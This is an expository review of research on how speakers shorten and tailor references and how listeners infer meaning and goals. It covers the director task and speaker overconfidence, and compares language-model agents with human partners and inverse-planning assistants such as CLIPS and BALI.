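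The Builder's silence might seem to contradict the idea that people shorten their instructions only with a listener's help. But the Architect could see his work, and a correctly placed block is as good as an "okay". Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, had directors instruct people in building Lego models. Pairs were much slower when the director couldn't see the builder's workspace, even though they could still talk. Directors who can see the work can change an instruction halfway through a sentence. (Partners who see different things have further problems, because they may disagree about what there is to choose from.)

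People may also drop agreed names when the task changes. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, had nine pairs pick out plastic pieces and then build an animal from them. One pair called a piece "the wrench" while finding it, then switched to "the leg" when building a lion, without discussing the change. Sixteen times, people found that a piece didn't fit where they had expected and went back to its old name. So to know what a word means, the listener needs to know the pair's current goal as well as their shared history.

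### Whether language models shorten their descriptions

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a tangram game and compared them with 42 human pairs from an earlier collection. The board had 20 pieces, and partners swapped roles after each correct choice. The agents found the target in 95 per cent of rounds, and people found it in nearly all of them. The agents used about 129 words per round (117,026 words in 905 rounds), while people used about 21 (68,187 words in 3,288 rounds). The agents' descriptions were long in the first round and stayed long.

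The agents used the same words as each other. To test whether this came from talking together, Wang and colleagues built artificial pairs by matching a round from one real pair with a round from another, with the same target at about the same point in the game. Human partners shared more wording than the artificial pairs, and the gap grew over time. For GPT-5, there was no statistically reliable difference between real and artificial pairs. Two copies of the same model would describe a piece in much the same way whether or not they had talked to each other.

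The agents had fewer chances to develop a shorthand, though. A game ended as soon as an agent revealed the label that identified the target, so the agents' games averaged 20 rounds, compared with 78 for people. With 20 pieces on the board, each piece came up about once per agent game and about four times per human game. The researchers also set GPT-5's verbosity to medium, and they tested only that one model, from August 2025. The results are better evidence that GPT-5 starts with too many words than that it would never learn to use fewer.

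*TRACE* (2026) cites Zeng and colleagues, who also found that vision-language models systematically failed to shorten their references from turn to turn. Models seem to do better as listeners. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Hua and Artzi found that leading models could follow a partner's increasingly short messages, though they didn't shorten their own. In a 2025 test that Wang and colleagues also cite, models that only overheard a conversation failed to keep track of the names the partners were developing. People also find this harder when they overhear a conversation than when they take part in it.

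*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes experiments with speakers based on Gemma-3-12B, a Google model. According to Wang and colleagues, shorthand emerged only when training rewarded both success and short messages. If training rewards only success, a long description that works gets the same reward as a short one. For human pairs, shorter descriptions saved effort on both sides, because the director had to say every word and the partner had to listen.

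## When speaker and listener see different things: the director task

In the tangram game, both partners had the same 12 figures to choose from, but people giving instructions often can't count on the listener having the same options. A cook who asks a helper for "the small pan" may not know that there is an even smaller one on the shelf behind the cook. Privileged information is anything that only one of the two can see or knows about. It causes trouble because the two people then have different distractors to rule out. "The small pan" is a distinguishing description among the pans the cook can see, but the helper can also see the smaller pan, which fits the description better and is the wrong one.

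The helper could avoid the mistake by considering only the pans the cook can also see. Since the late 1990s, psychologists have used a game called the director task to test whether listeners do this.

### The hidden candle

In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) sat two people on opposite sides of a shelf with 16 slots. Covers hid a few slots from one of them, the director, who had a photograph of how the objects should end up and told the other, the listener, what to move. The director was a research assistant following a script, but none of the 20 listeners suspected this during the game. The two swapped roles once during practice so that listeners would understand what the director could see.

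In each of 12 rounds, one scripted instruction fitted one object from the director's side and a different one from the listener's. For example, the shelf held three candles, and the director could see only the two larger ones. When he asked for "the small candle", he meant the medium-sized one, but the listener could also see a smaller candle in a slot hidden from the director. In half the rounds, the researchers replaced the hidden competitor with an unrelated object, such as a toy monkey.

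Listeners reached for the hidden competitor in 23 per cent of the rounds that had one. They stopped themselves in about a quarter of these cases and moved it in the rest (17 per cent of those rounds). They never reached for the unrelated objects. An eye tracker showed that they looked at the hidden slot an average of 1.01 times when it held a competitor and 0.65 times when it didn't. The competitor also raised the median time to settle on the right object from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds.

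A second experiment tested whether some of the first listeners had lost track of which slots the director couldn't see. This time, 40 new listeners put the objects into the hidden slots themselves, and they still reached for or grabbed the competitor 20 per cent of the time.

*The Division of Labor in Communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2021) reports even higher figures from a 2003 version by Keysar, Lin and Barr. People tried to move the hidden object in 30 per cent of cases, and 71 per cent of people did so at least once in four opportunities. If everyone had the same 30 per cent chance of a mistake each time, 76 per cent would make at least one (1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76). This is close to the observed 71 per cent, so the mistakes seem to come from most people occasionally rather than from a few who misunderstood the game.

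Keysar and his co-authors concluded in 2000 that listeners sometimes begin with whatever fits the speaker's words from their own point of view, then use what they know about the speaker to correct themselves. This takes little effort and usually works, because speakers tend to adapt what they say to the listener and can point out mistakes. But the researchers acknowledged that their results also fitted a milder theory, in which knowing what the speaker can see makes listeners less likely to consider an object hidden from the speaker, but doesn't rule it out.

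### Whether listeners use the speaker's view from the start

Other eye-tracking experiments support the milder theory. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) used coloured shapes and found that, from the earliest moments, listeners favoured a shape both people could see over a matching one hidden from the speaker, although the hidden shape still distracted them. In Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), a listener might see a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box, with only the small box hidden from the speaker. When the speaker began to say "the big duck", listeners started looking at the duck before they heard the noun, since a speaker who could see only one box had no need to call it big.

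The original experiments also showed signs of this. Keysar and colleagues reported that in the five seconds before the critical instruction, listeners in the second experiment looked at the shared objects more than the hidden ones. They seemed to be preparing to choose from the objects both people could see, but the instruction then drew some of them to the hidden object.

Heller and her co-authors also objected that the candle test was unfair, because the hidden candle is the smallest one there and so fits "the small candle" better than the intended one does. They argued that a fairer test would use two objects that fit the words equally well. *Perspective-taking across cultures* gives some support to this. It describes an experiment in which Taiwanese and British adults were equally egocentric, whereas Wu and colleagues had earlier found no egocentrism in people's choices. It suggests that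 the results differed probably because Wu's director used ambiguous descriptions, which prompted people to think about what she could see, while the descriptions in the later experiment fit the hidden objects best.

The original experiments also lacked a condition in which both people could see the competitor, a comparison Brown-Schmidt and Hanna asked for in 2011. If the director could see all three candles, presumably almost everyone would choose the smallest. When it was hidden from him in the first experiment, the figure was 17 per cent, so listeners were taking considerable account of his view. The 17 per cent counts as a failure only if one expects listeners to ignore the hidden candle completely.

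### Attention or perspective-taking

*Error rate on the director's task* distinguishes three steps at which a listener can go wrong: working out what the speaker sees, keeping it in mind, and using it to interpret the instruction. But a listener might also get everything right without thinking about the speaker, by ignoring the covered slots. In *The director task*, Rubio-Fernández (2016) argues that the usual measures can't distinguish this strategy from perspective-taking, so good performance may only show good selective attention.

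Rubio-Fernández tested this with 21 pairs of students at University College London, using real participants as directors. Each person saw a four-cell grid on a computer, with one cell grey. Both had been told that the director's grey cell was empty while the listener's contained an object. Halfway through, she secretly moved the director's grey cell, so that the director could now see the object in the listener's grey cell. A director who saw an orange fish and a blue one would ask for "the orange fish". The listener, whose blue fish was in the grey cell, might wonder why the director hadn't just said "the fish".

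People often mention colours they don't need to, so the listeners had an innocent explanation available. Even so, 16 of the 21 came to suspect that the director could see into the grey cell. Their looks at that cell had become less frequent in the first half of the game but increased again during the second. Four others noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the grey cell. By the usual standards those four were the best at taking the director's perspective, though they had probably thought about her least. (The last listener thought the director was just being helpful.)

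Rubio-Fernández asked people about suspicions directly after the game, which may have encouraged them to report some, but their eye movements and the examples they gave make it unlikely that they invented every suspicion. Because everyone clicked on the correct objects, her experiment doesn't explain why people pick up the wrong candle. It does show that looking at a hidden object can be part of keeping track of what the speaker knows.

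She also points out that people normally know about things they can't see. The cook may well remember the pan on the shelf behind the helper. The director task requires listeners to assume that the director knows only about what he can see, which is an odd rule to follow in conversation. In some computer versions, the director is just a picture of a person. Santiesteban and colleagues found in 2015 that people did about as well when a camera replaced the picture, and concluded that people don't think much about minds in this task. Rubio-Fernández replies that the picture didn't have a mind either.

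This dispute is about why listeners make mistakes. The speaker faces the same practical problem whether the listener paid too little attention or failed to consider the speaker's point of view.

### A mixture of two views

In 2016, Heller, Parisien and Stevenson proposed a model in which listeners use both points of view at once. Let w be the weight that a listener gives to his own view. The probability that he chooses object o after hearing words u is then

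P(o | u) = w × P(o | u, listener's view) + (1 − w) × P(o | u, speaker's view)

The listener gives weight w to his own view and the rest to the speaker's. At w = 0 he considers only what the speaker can see, and at w = 1 he ignores the difference between their views. For "the small candle", the probability of choosing the hidden candle is 1 from his own view and 0 from the speaker's, so he chooses it with probability w. At w = 0.3, he makes a mistake 30 per cent of the time, although the speaker thinks the instruction is unambiguous.

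The mistakes become less common if the hidden object fits only as well as the intended one. Suppose both people can see a cassette tape, and the listener can also see a roll of sticky tape:

| What the speaker says | Hidden object's probability in the listener's view | In the speaker's view | Mistakes at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the small candle" | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| "the tape" | 1/2 | 0 | 15% |
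| "the cassette tape" | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A listener can therefore seem twice as egocentric in one experiment as in another, even if he weighs the two views the same way in both. This is a numerical version of Heller's objection to the candle.

The 2003 version used eight critical instructions, and the hidden object was clearly the better fit in three of them ("bottom block", "large measuring cup" and "small candle"). If the two objects fitted equally well in the other five, the average error rate would be (3w + 5w/2)/8, or about 0.69w. The observed rate of 30 per cent then gives a w of about 0.44. This rough estimate is close to the approximately equal weighting that Heller and her co-authors found.

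The model also gives the amount of information the speaker left out. Among the objects she can see, "the small candle" fits only one, so she has no need to say more. For a listener with w = 0.3, the intended candle has a probability of 0.7, so the instruction is about 0.5 bits short (log₂(1/0.7)).

### What speakers add when they can't see everything

The formula doesn't explain why w should have one value rather than another. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that considering another person's view takes effort, and that each person decides how much effort to make partly by guessing how much the other will. They added the two views to an RSA model, with a penalty for attending to the partner's view. With no penalty, both people should give the partner's view full weight. At one moderate penalty, the best weight was 0.36 for the speaker and 0.51 for the listener. At very high penalties, it fell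 to zero. The exact numbers depend on the settings they chose.

In the director task, the speaker knows that the covered slots may contain objects she can't see. If she were sure the listener would ignore those objects, she would have no reason to say more than it takes to distinguish the target from the objects she can see. But if he might consider them, each extra word rules out some of the objects that could be hidden there.

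Suppose she can see one blue striped star, and the listener can see one further object. It is equally likely to have any of four shapes, four colours and four textures. If it fits her description, a listener who uses only his own view will choose it half the time. With w = 0.3, the chance of a mistake is 0.3 × 1/2 × the chance that the hidden object fits:

- "the star": 0.15 × 1/4 = 3.75%
- "the blue star": 0.15 × 1/16 = 0.94%
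- "the blue striped star": 0.15 × 1/64 = 0.23%

The first extra word removes nearly three percentage points of risk, and the second removes less than one. How many words are worth adding depends on how much typing they take, how bad a mistake would be, and how much the speaker trusts the listener to consider what she can see.

To test whether real speakers add such words, Hawkins and colleagues analysed 83 pairs of people who played a game online. The speaker typed a description of one object in a 3 × 3 grid. In half the rounds, curtains hid two cells from the speaker, who knew that the listener could see what was in them. When the target was the only object of its shape that the speaker could see, speakers used 1.3 more words on average if there were curtains. They were somewhat more likely to mention the colour and much more likely to mention the texture. By comparison, putting a second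 object of the same shape in full view added 0.6 words.

The hidden objects never had the target's shape, so naming the shape would always have been enough. But the speaker couldn't see those objects, so it was reasonable for her to add words in case one of them had the same shape. The extra words count as overspecification when judged against the whole grid, or against only the objects she could see. Speakers seldom know exactly what a listener is choosing between, which probably explains some of the "unnecessary" detail people give outside the laboratory.

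The results supported the prediction that speakers allow for hidden objects, but not that they compromise between their own view and the listener's. The fitted model gave the listener's view nearly full weight. Hawkins and his co-authors suggest the game was too easy for effort to matter. Listeners missed the target in only 2.5 per cent of rounds.

### Scripted and unscripted directors

If listeners expect speakers to allow for hidden objects, a director who never does so could mislead them. The directors in Keysar's experiments read from a script written to include ambiguous phrases such as "the tape". Hawkins and his co-authors therefore repeated the 2003 version online. Some directors had to send the original wording for the critical objects, while others could write anything that didn't rely on positions in the grid.

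Listeners tried to move the hidden object in 51 per cent of the critical rounds when directors used scripted wording, and in 20 per cent when directors chose their own words. Even when they chose correctly, listeners who received scripted instructions held the mouse over the hidden object for longer than over an unrelated object in the same place, while those who received unscripted instructions did not. The final sample had 116 pairs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

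The directors could not know what was behind the curtains, but their extra words often ruled out the hidden object. One wrote "the clear audio cassette tape" when she could see only one thing anyone would call a tape. In an earlier version of the paper, *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018), independent judges rated how well each description fitted the intended object and the hidden one. The scripted phrases fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, while the directors' own phrases fitted the intended object much better. The more a phrase favoured the intended object, the fewer mistakes listeners made (a correlation of −0.81).

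Extra detail didn't always help. The intended brush was a round hairbrush and the hidden one a flat hairbrush, so most additional words described both, and this item produced the most mistakes with unscripted directors. A speaker who can't see the alternative doesn't know which word would rule it out, so she may say a good deal without mentioning the detail that matters. Length is also a poor guide to how well a description identifies an object. "Pyrex glass" may pick out a measuring cup better than "large measuring glass".

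With scripted and unscripted directors combined, listeners' error rate fell from 43 per cent on the first critical round to 30 per cent on the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues take this as evidence that listeners pay more attention to the speaker's view once they discover that she is doing less than they expected. A simpler explanation may be that after every mistake the object was put back and the pair had to try again, which would teach most people to be wary of hidden objects whatever they thought of the director.

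So scripted directors were responsible for many of the mistakes, but the error rate was still 20 per cent when speakers could say whatever they thought would help. That figure is probably a better guide than the 51 per cent to how egocentric listeners are in ordinary conversation.

### How well speakers think they were understood

Speakers in the curtain game could see that something was hidden from them. People often have no warning that a listener might take their words differently, and even those who have been warned can be too confident.

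Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked speakers to convey a particular meaning with an ambiguous sentence. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either person could have the gun. The study used 16 sentences and 40 pairs of speakers and listeners. The speaker knew the sentences were ambiguous. After reading each one aloud, she turned away and estimated whether the listener had understood.

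According to the Chicago Maroon, speakers believed that they had been understood 72 per cent of the time, but listeners understood only 61 per cent of the sentences. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning and listened to recordings estimated 56 per cent, so knowing the meaning was not enough to make people overconfident in this experiment. Keysar thought that the effort of speaking might partly explain the speakers' overconfidence, and that speakers knew which pauses and stresses they had used and expected them to be clearer than they were.

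Schonwlad's university news story, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong 46 per cent of the time, and gives 12 per cent for the opposite error. These percentages fit the other figures only if speakers believed that 46 per cent of the misunderstood sentences had been understood and that 12 per cent of the understood ones had not. The first error would then account for 18 per cent of all sentences and the second for 7 per cent. When speakers thought they had been understood, they would have been wrong about a quarter of the time (18 out of 72).

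Listeners were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. This weakens the process of acceptance that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs described, because a listener may sincerely say "okay" with the wrong meaning in mind and no reason to doubt it.

The sentences were deliberately hard, and speakers couldn't reword them or add context. Mistakes should be rarer in ordinary conversation, though speakers there will also be less alert to ambiguity. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* cites a later experiment with ambiguous phrases. Chinese speakers thought listeners had understood them 70 per cent of the time, which was 26 percentage points too high. The listeners, who were also Chinese, overestimated their own understanding by 41 points.

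A 1995 experiment by Keysar and Bly suggests that privileged information can make people overconfident even when they aren't the ones speaking. According to *Illusion of Transparency*, Keysar and Bly told some people that the old idiom "the goose hangs high" means the future looks good, and told others that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group expected uninformed listeners to understand the idiom the way it had been taught. This is hard to reconcile with the overhearers' accuracy, unless people judge ambiguity better when the other meaning is obvious, as it was with Angela and the gun.

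Knowing the listener well doesn't necessarily help. The University of Chicago's *All research* page says that speakers overestimate their success even more with close friends. It also describes a study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60 per cent of the patients, the incoming intern didn't recognise what the departing one considered the most important information, even though both thought the handover had gone well.

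### Estimating the listener's context

A speaker who suspects that the listener sees something different can ask. In a 2008 experiment by Brown-Schmidt, Gunlogson and Tanenhaus, people asked their partners about hidden objects when they needed that information for the task. Hawkins and colleagues think adding detail may take less effort than asking when the only aim is to get the listener to the right object.

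Both remedies become harder to use when the message goes through a third party. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, notes that people in conversation stop to fix a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. AI agents that write and summarise messages for people can remove these chances to correct a misunderstanding. In one invented example, a head of state asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry, without saying whether to prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant assumes the more serious meaning, the ministry's own assistant reads the letter as an order, and the minister sees only a confident summary.

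Nobody in this chain can see that the first assistant made a choice. The example is hypothetical, but in a 2025 study cited by Abbaschian, Cemri and colleagues found that communication breakdown between agents was one of the three main categories of failure in multi-agent AI systems. Abbaschian also cites a 2016 study in which Corti and Gillespie found that people are less likely to start clearing up a misunderstanding when they know they are talking to an artificial agent.

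An AI agent may lack information the user has, but it may also have read files that the user has forgotten or never opened. The user is then in the director's position, and a request that seems to her to fit only one thing may better fit something else in those files. The number of bits an instruction must supply therefore depends on what the listener sees and knows, which the speaker can only estimate.

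## From naming objects to requesting actions: inferring the speaker's plan

A listener can often see what the speaker is doing as well as what she is talking about. If someone walking down a corridor asks, "Can you hold that door?", she obviously means the door ahead of her, although the words fit the door she just passed equally well. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to introduce a program that interprets requests partly from the speaker's actions.

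In most of the experiments so far, the listener had to pick out an object. When the speaker requests an action, he has to pick out a task, and each candidate task is part of a plan for reaching some goal of hers. He therefore has more to work out, but he also has more evidence, because the speaker's own actions are usually part of the same plan.

### Routes instead of objects

Actions are harder to list than objects, since even a small building has a huge number of possible routes. In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) applied the RSA model's reasoning without listing every route. They trained one set of neural networks to turn directions into actions (the base listener) and another to turn actions into directions (the base speaker). Given an instruction, the base listener proposes 40 likely action sequences, and the base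 speaker estimates how likely a person would be to describe each one in those words. The program chooses the sequence with the best combination of listener and speaker scores.

In one of the virtual hallways, the instruction was to walk along the blue carpet "and you pass two objects". The base listener passed two objects but kept going until it reached a sofa. The combined program stopped earlier, because a person who meant the longer route would more likely have said "go to the sofa". The same inference applies in the game with the green circle, where a speaker who meant the square could have used a clearer word.

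Taking the speaker into account in this way raised the program's accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points on whole routes and by 3 to 5 on single sentences. It added about 2 points in two other settings and nothing in a third. Ten listener networks combined with ten speaker networks did better than twenty listener networks alone, so the gains did not come just from using more networks.

The gains were much larger when the program gave the directions. Here the base speaker proposed 20 candidates for each sentence, and the base listener estimated whether each would lead to the right actions. People then tried to follow the results, and reached the intended outcome this often:

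| Setting | Base speaker | Speaker that considers the listener | Directions written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallways | 62.8% | 75.2% | 73.2% |
| Coloured beakers | 29.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Row of figures | 31.3% | 69.3% | 78.0% |
| Tangram shapes | 60.0% | 88.0% | 66.0% |

One likely reason for the difference is that the base speaker's directions were poor to begin with, while people had already tried, not always successfully, to write clear ones. In one tangram example, neither the person's instruction nor the base speaker's specified where to put a shape back. The improved speaker included the position, since its simulated listener could otherwise have put the shape in the wrong place.

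### Working back to the plan

The people who wrote those directions were not doing anything else at the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted a program that could help someone who was already busy with a task. They call it cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, or CLIPS. Ordinary planning starts with a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and looks for a goal that would make sense of them. CLIPS does this with actions and words together:

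1. It lists the goals the speaker might have and gives each the same prior probability.
2. For each goal, it works out a joint plan, meaning a way for the speaker and the assistant to reach the goal together.
3. It calculates how likely the speaker's actions would be under each plan. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the expected total cost of reaching the goal after taking that action. The number β sets how consistently people choose efficient actions, much as α does for words in the RSA model.
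4. It calculates how likely the speaker's words would be under each plan. CLIPS assumes that she mentions a few important actions from the next part of the plan, and a language model estimates how likely a person would be to put them in the words she used.
5. It combines these to get the posterior, which is the probability of each goal given everything the assistant has seen and heard.
6. It chooses whichever action has the lowest expected cost, averaged over the possible goals according to their probabilities.

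Leaving out the details of the plans, step 5 is

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

The assistant leaves its own actions out of this calculation. Otherwise, after standing still for a while, it might conclude that the speaker's goal needs no help.

CLIPS models a speaker who chooses at random which important actions to mention, without looking for the most informative thing to say. It therefore relies less than the RSA model on what she could have said instead, and more on what she is trying to do.

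### Two red keys

An invented example shows how the words and actions combine. A hallway has a shed door at the left end and a cellar door at the right. Each door has its own red key, and both keys hang next to the listener, who knows which is which. The speaker starts in the middle, and the listener thinks she is equally likely to want the shed or the cellar. She then takes two steps to the left and says, "Bring me the red key."

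The words fit both keys, so they don't change the odds. But suppose that at each step, someone going to the shed moves left with a probability of 2/3, and someone going to the cellar does so with a probability of 1/3. Two steps to the left then have a probability of 4/9 if she wants the shed and 1/9 if she wants the cellar. They are four times likelier under the first goal, so

P(shed) = (0.5 × 4/9) / (0.5 × 4/9 + 0.5 × 1/9) = 0.8

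The speaker's steps supplied about 0.68 of the 1 bit needed to choose between the keys, and the sentence supplied none.

If the listener was in another room and only heard her, the probability stays at 0.5, and he will bring the wrong key half the time. "Bring me the shed key" would solve the problem, but the speaker may not realise that she needs to say it. Only she knows about her steps, so the request still seems clear to her.

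The listener doesn't have to choose the likelier key, either. Suppose that bringing the wrong one wastes 10 steps, and carrying both is as much trouble as 3 steps. If he saw her move, taking the shed key costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 steps on average, so he should take only that one. If he didn't, either key alone costs 5 steps on average, and he should take both. (A machine could also ask which one she wants. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, train one to do this when someone asks for "the cup" in a home with several.)

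### Mazes and dinner tables

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 household ones. In the mazes, a person wants one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, and a robot can fetch keys and open doors. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. In one problem, the person asks for "the red key" when there are three, and CLIPS uses her movements to work out which one she needs. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, so CLIPS fetches both. The household problems had 6 to 12 possible goals. In one, someone puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each.

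The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with a literal listener that carried out the command without considering the person's goal. They also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, and asked 100 people to judge the mazes. "Correct help" in the table is the share of the chosen keys, doors or household items that were right:

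| Method | Mazes: probability given to true goal | Mazes: correct help | Household: probability given to true goal | Household: correct help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Literal listener (more efficient version) | – | 65% | – | 64% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | – | – |

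Guessing among four gems would give the true one a probability of 0.25, so the person's actions alone revealed little about her goal, but they were much more useful when combined with her words. Someone who walks left could want almost anything on that side of the maze, but if she also asks for a red key, only a few plans still make sense.

CLIPS chose the right help 97 per cent of the time in the mazes, although it was often unsure which gem the person wanted. In one problem, the person goes to pick up a red key and asks for a yellow one. She could want any of three gems, but the robot should bring the same yellow key for all of them. In another, she asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both of the likely gems. So an instruction can be sufficient even if it leaves the goal uncertain, as long as one action suits all the remaining goals.

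CLIPS's probabilities for the gems also correlated closely with the human judges' average judgements (0.93), as did its choices of help (0.96). This is good evidence that people interpret such requests in a similar way to CLIPS, but it doesn't show how well CLIPS would work with real speakers, because the researchers wrote the instructions and decided how the person moved. They also set the action costs by hand and specified which kinds of action a speaker was likely to mention.

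GPT-4V probably scored low more because it misread the images than because it misunderstood the requests. It was given only the final frame of each animation, made up labels for objects, and failed to notice which gems were behind which doors. Later models have done much better. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 30 two-player mazes. The judgements of OpenAI's o3 correlated with people's at 0.81, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o. The paper's own method, in which a language model writes out the rules and possible goals before a program does the inverse planning, reached 0.78.

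*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) presented similar problems as text and a grid. In one, a person walks to a red door and asks only for the red key, but a yellow door also blocks her way, so the assistant should bring her a yellow key too. Given seven worked examples, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as 52 human participants. Explicit inverse planning is therefore no longer the only way to do well on these puzzles, though it has the advantage of showing which goals the assistant considered and how likely it found them.

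Knowing the speaker's goal can also help a listener work out what the speaker said. In *SIFToM*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a simulated household robot interpret speech obscured by noise, accents or mispronunciation, using the person's likely goal and plan. Its accuracy on difficult instructions approached that of people.

### Speakers who take the long way round

Inverse planning works only if people's actions depend on their goals. In the hallway example, a step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the journey, one there and one back. Under the formula in step 3, each step to the left is e^(2β) times as likely for someone going to the shed as for someone going to the cellar. At β = 0.35, this ratio is about 2, as before. At β = 1, it is about 7.4, so two steps to the left give the shed a probability of 0.98.

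If the speaker wants the cellar and only went left to get her coat, the second listener will be almost certain that the wrong key is the one she wants. An assistant that assumes people act efficiently can work from shorter instructions, but it will also be more confident when it is wrong.

CLIPS reduces this risk by considering 33 values of β, from 1/8 to 32, and giving more weight to the ones that fit the person's behaviour. It still failed on one maze, where the person moved inefficiently towards the gem she wanted, and CLIPS inferred the wrong goal and confidently acted on it.

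In the main tests, the assistant stopped updating its beliefs once it heard the instruction. When the researchers let it continue to learn from the person's movements, it chose the right help in every maze. The version that used only actions improved even more, from 43 to 88 per cent. Watching the person a little longer can therefore make up for much of what an instruction leaves out, if the assistant has time to wait. In one household task, though, waiting led the assistant and the simulated person to keep adjusting to each other, and they never finished.

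### A task that is not on the list

Another limitation of CLIPS is that it considers only the goals on its list and divides all the probability among them, which watching for longer cannot fix.

Suppose the speaker in the hallway wants to open the garage, which is also to the left and has a red key in a drawer. If the listener hasn't thought of the garage, he will still give the shed a probability of 0.8. Her steps are consistent with going to the shed, so he has no reason to suspect that he has overlooked another goal.

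If she had walked out of the front door instead, neither the shed nor the cellar would explain it. But the calculation might still give 0.8, because it depends only on how much better one explanation is than the other. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001 give the same answer as 4/9 and 1/9. To notice the problem, an assistant must also check whether its best explanation fits what she did.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes robots that make this kind of check and can recognise some cases where nothing on their list explains what a person did. But a wrong explanation may fit well enough that the robot treats the remaining mismatch as noise, as with the garage. When nothing fits, the robot can't tell whether its list is missing a goal or its model of how people behave is wrong.

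A longer list would help, but CLIPS goes through every goal, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes impractical when there are too many. Zhi-Xuan writes in *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* that inverse planning from actions alone can handle hundreds of goals. Another option is to generate a few plausible goals and test only those. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, using a game in which people guess what word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. A program that proposed words from the letters already stacked together, then checked them by inverse planning, was about as accurate as one that considered hundreds of words. Misleading combinations of letters led both people and the program to guess the wrong words.

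### Letting a language model write the list

More recent systems use language models to propose the goals. *AutoToM* (2025) has one suggest a small number of hypotheses about what a person wants or believes, and discards the unlikely ones before making a Bayesian calculation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents GOOD, a method that updates the list of possible goals during a conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and later add "no dairy". After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. Ma and colleagues don't claim that this process will find the best answer, or even that it will settle on one.

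GOOD uses only what the person says. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine words and actions in a kitchen assistant called BALI. If someone says she wants a quick Italian dinner and starts boiling water, a language model suggests dishes that fit both, then adds or drops some as she continues. They tested it in 967 simulated cooking sessions. The simulated cook was making one of 30 recipes, but the assistant didn't have the list:

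| Method | Right dish was first guess | Right dish in top three | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD (words only) | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |

When BALI asked no questions, its first guess was hardly better than GOOD's. It wasted far fewer steps, but this may be partly because it plans several steps ahead and GOOD doesn't. BALI's guesses about the dish improved more when it asked roughly two questions per session.

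Without questions, BALI took 4.9 extra steps, which fell to 1.9 when the researchers gave it the list of recipes. Not knowing the possible recipes therefore added about three steps in a recipe that took 23 on average. The increase would probably be larger with real people, since the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, address the question of when a list is long enough. Their robot arm helps people who are controlling it with a joystick, so its evidence is their movements rather than their words. A language model makes many separate suggestions about what the person might want to do, and the program groups together those that mean the same thing. It then estimates

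coverage = 1 − (goals suggested only once / total suggestions)

and stops when this reaches 0.95. With 40 suggestions, for example, it can stop if only two goals have come up just once. If the person's movements go against every goal on the list, the robot stops helping and the language model tries again. In a test with 12 people, 11 preferred this system to the alternatives, including controlling the arm entirely by themselves. They took about as long to finish as they did without help, but spent less of that time using the joystick.

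Coverage measures how often the language model would suggest something new, not the chance that the list includes what the person wants. If the model never suggests a particular task, the formula can't detect that it is missing. The program also drops goals that come up only once, which are likely to be the unusual ones. The robot can discover its mistake only if the person moves in a way that none of the listed goals would explain.

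Words can fix this more directly. In Dale and Reiter's algorithms, each word could only rule candidates out. With GOOD or BALI, a word can also add one, because the language model suggests candidates based on what the speaker said. For example, mentioning the garage can add the garage key as a candidate, even if the listener had never considered it.

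## Guessing or asking: the Build What I Mean experiment

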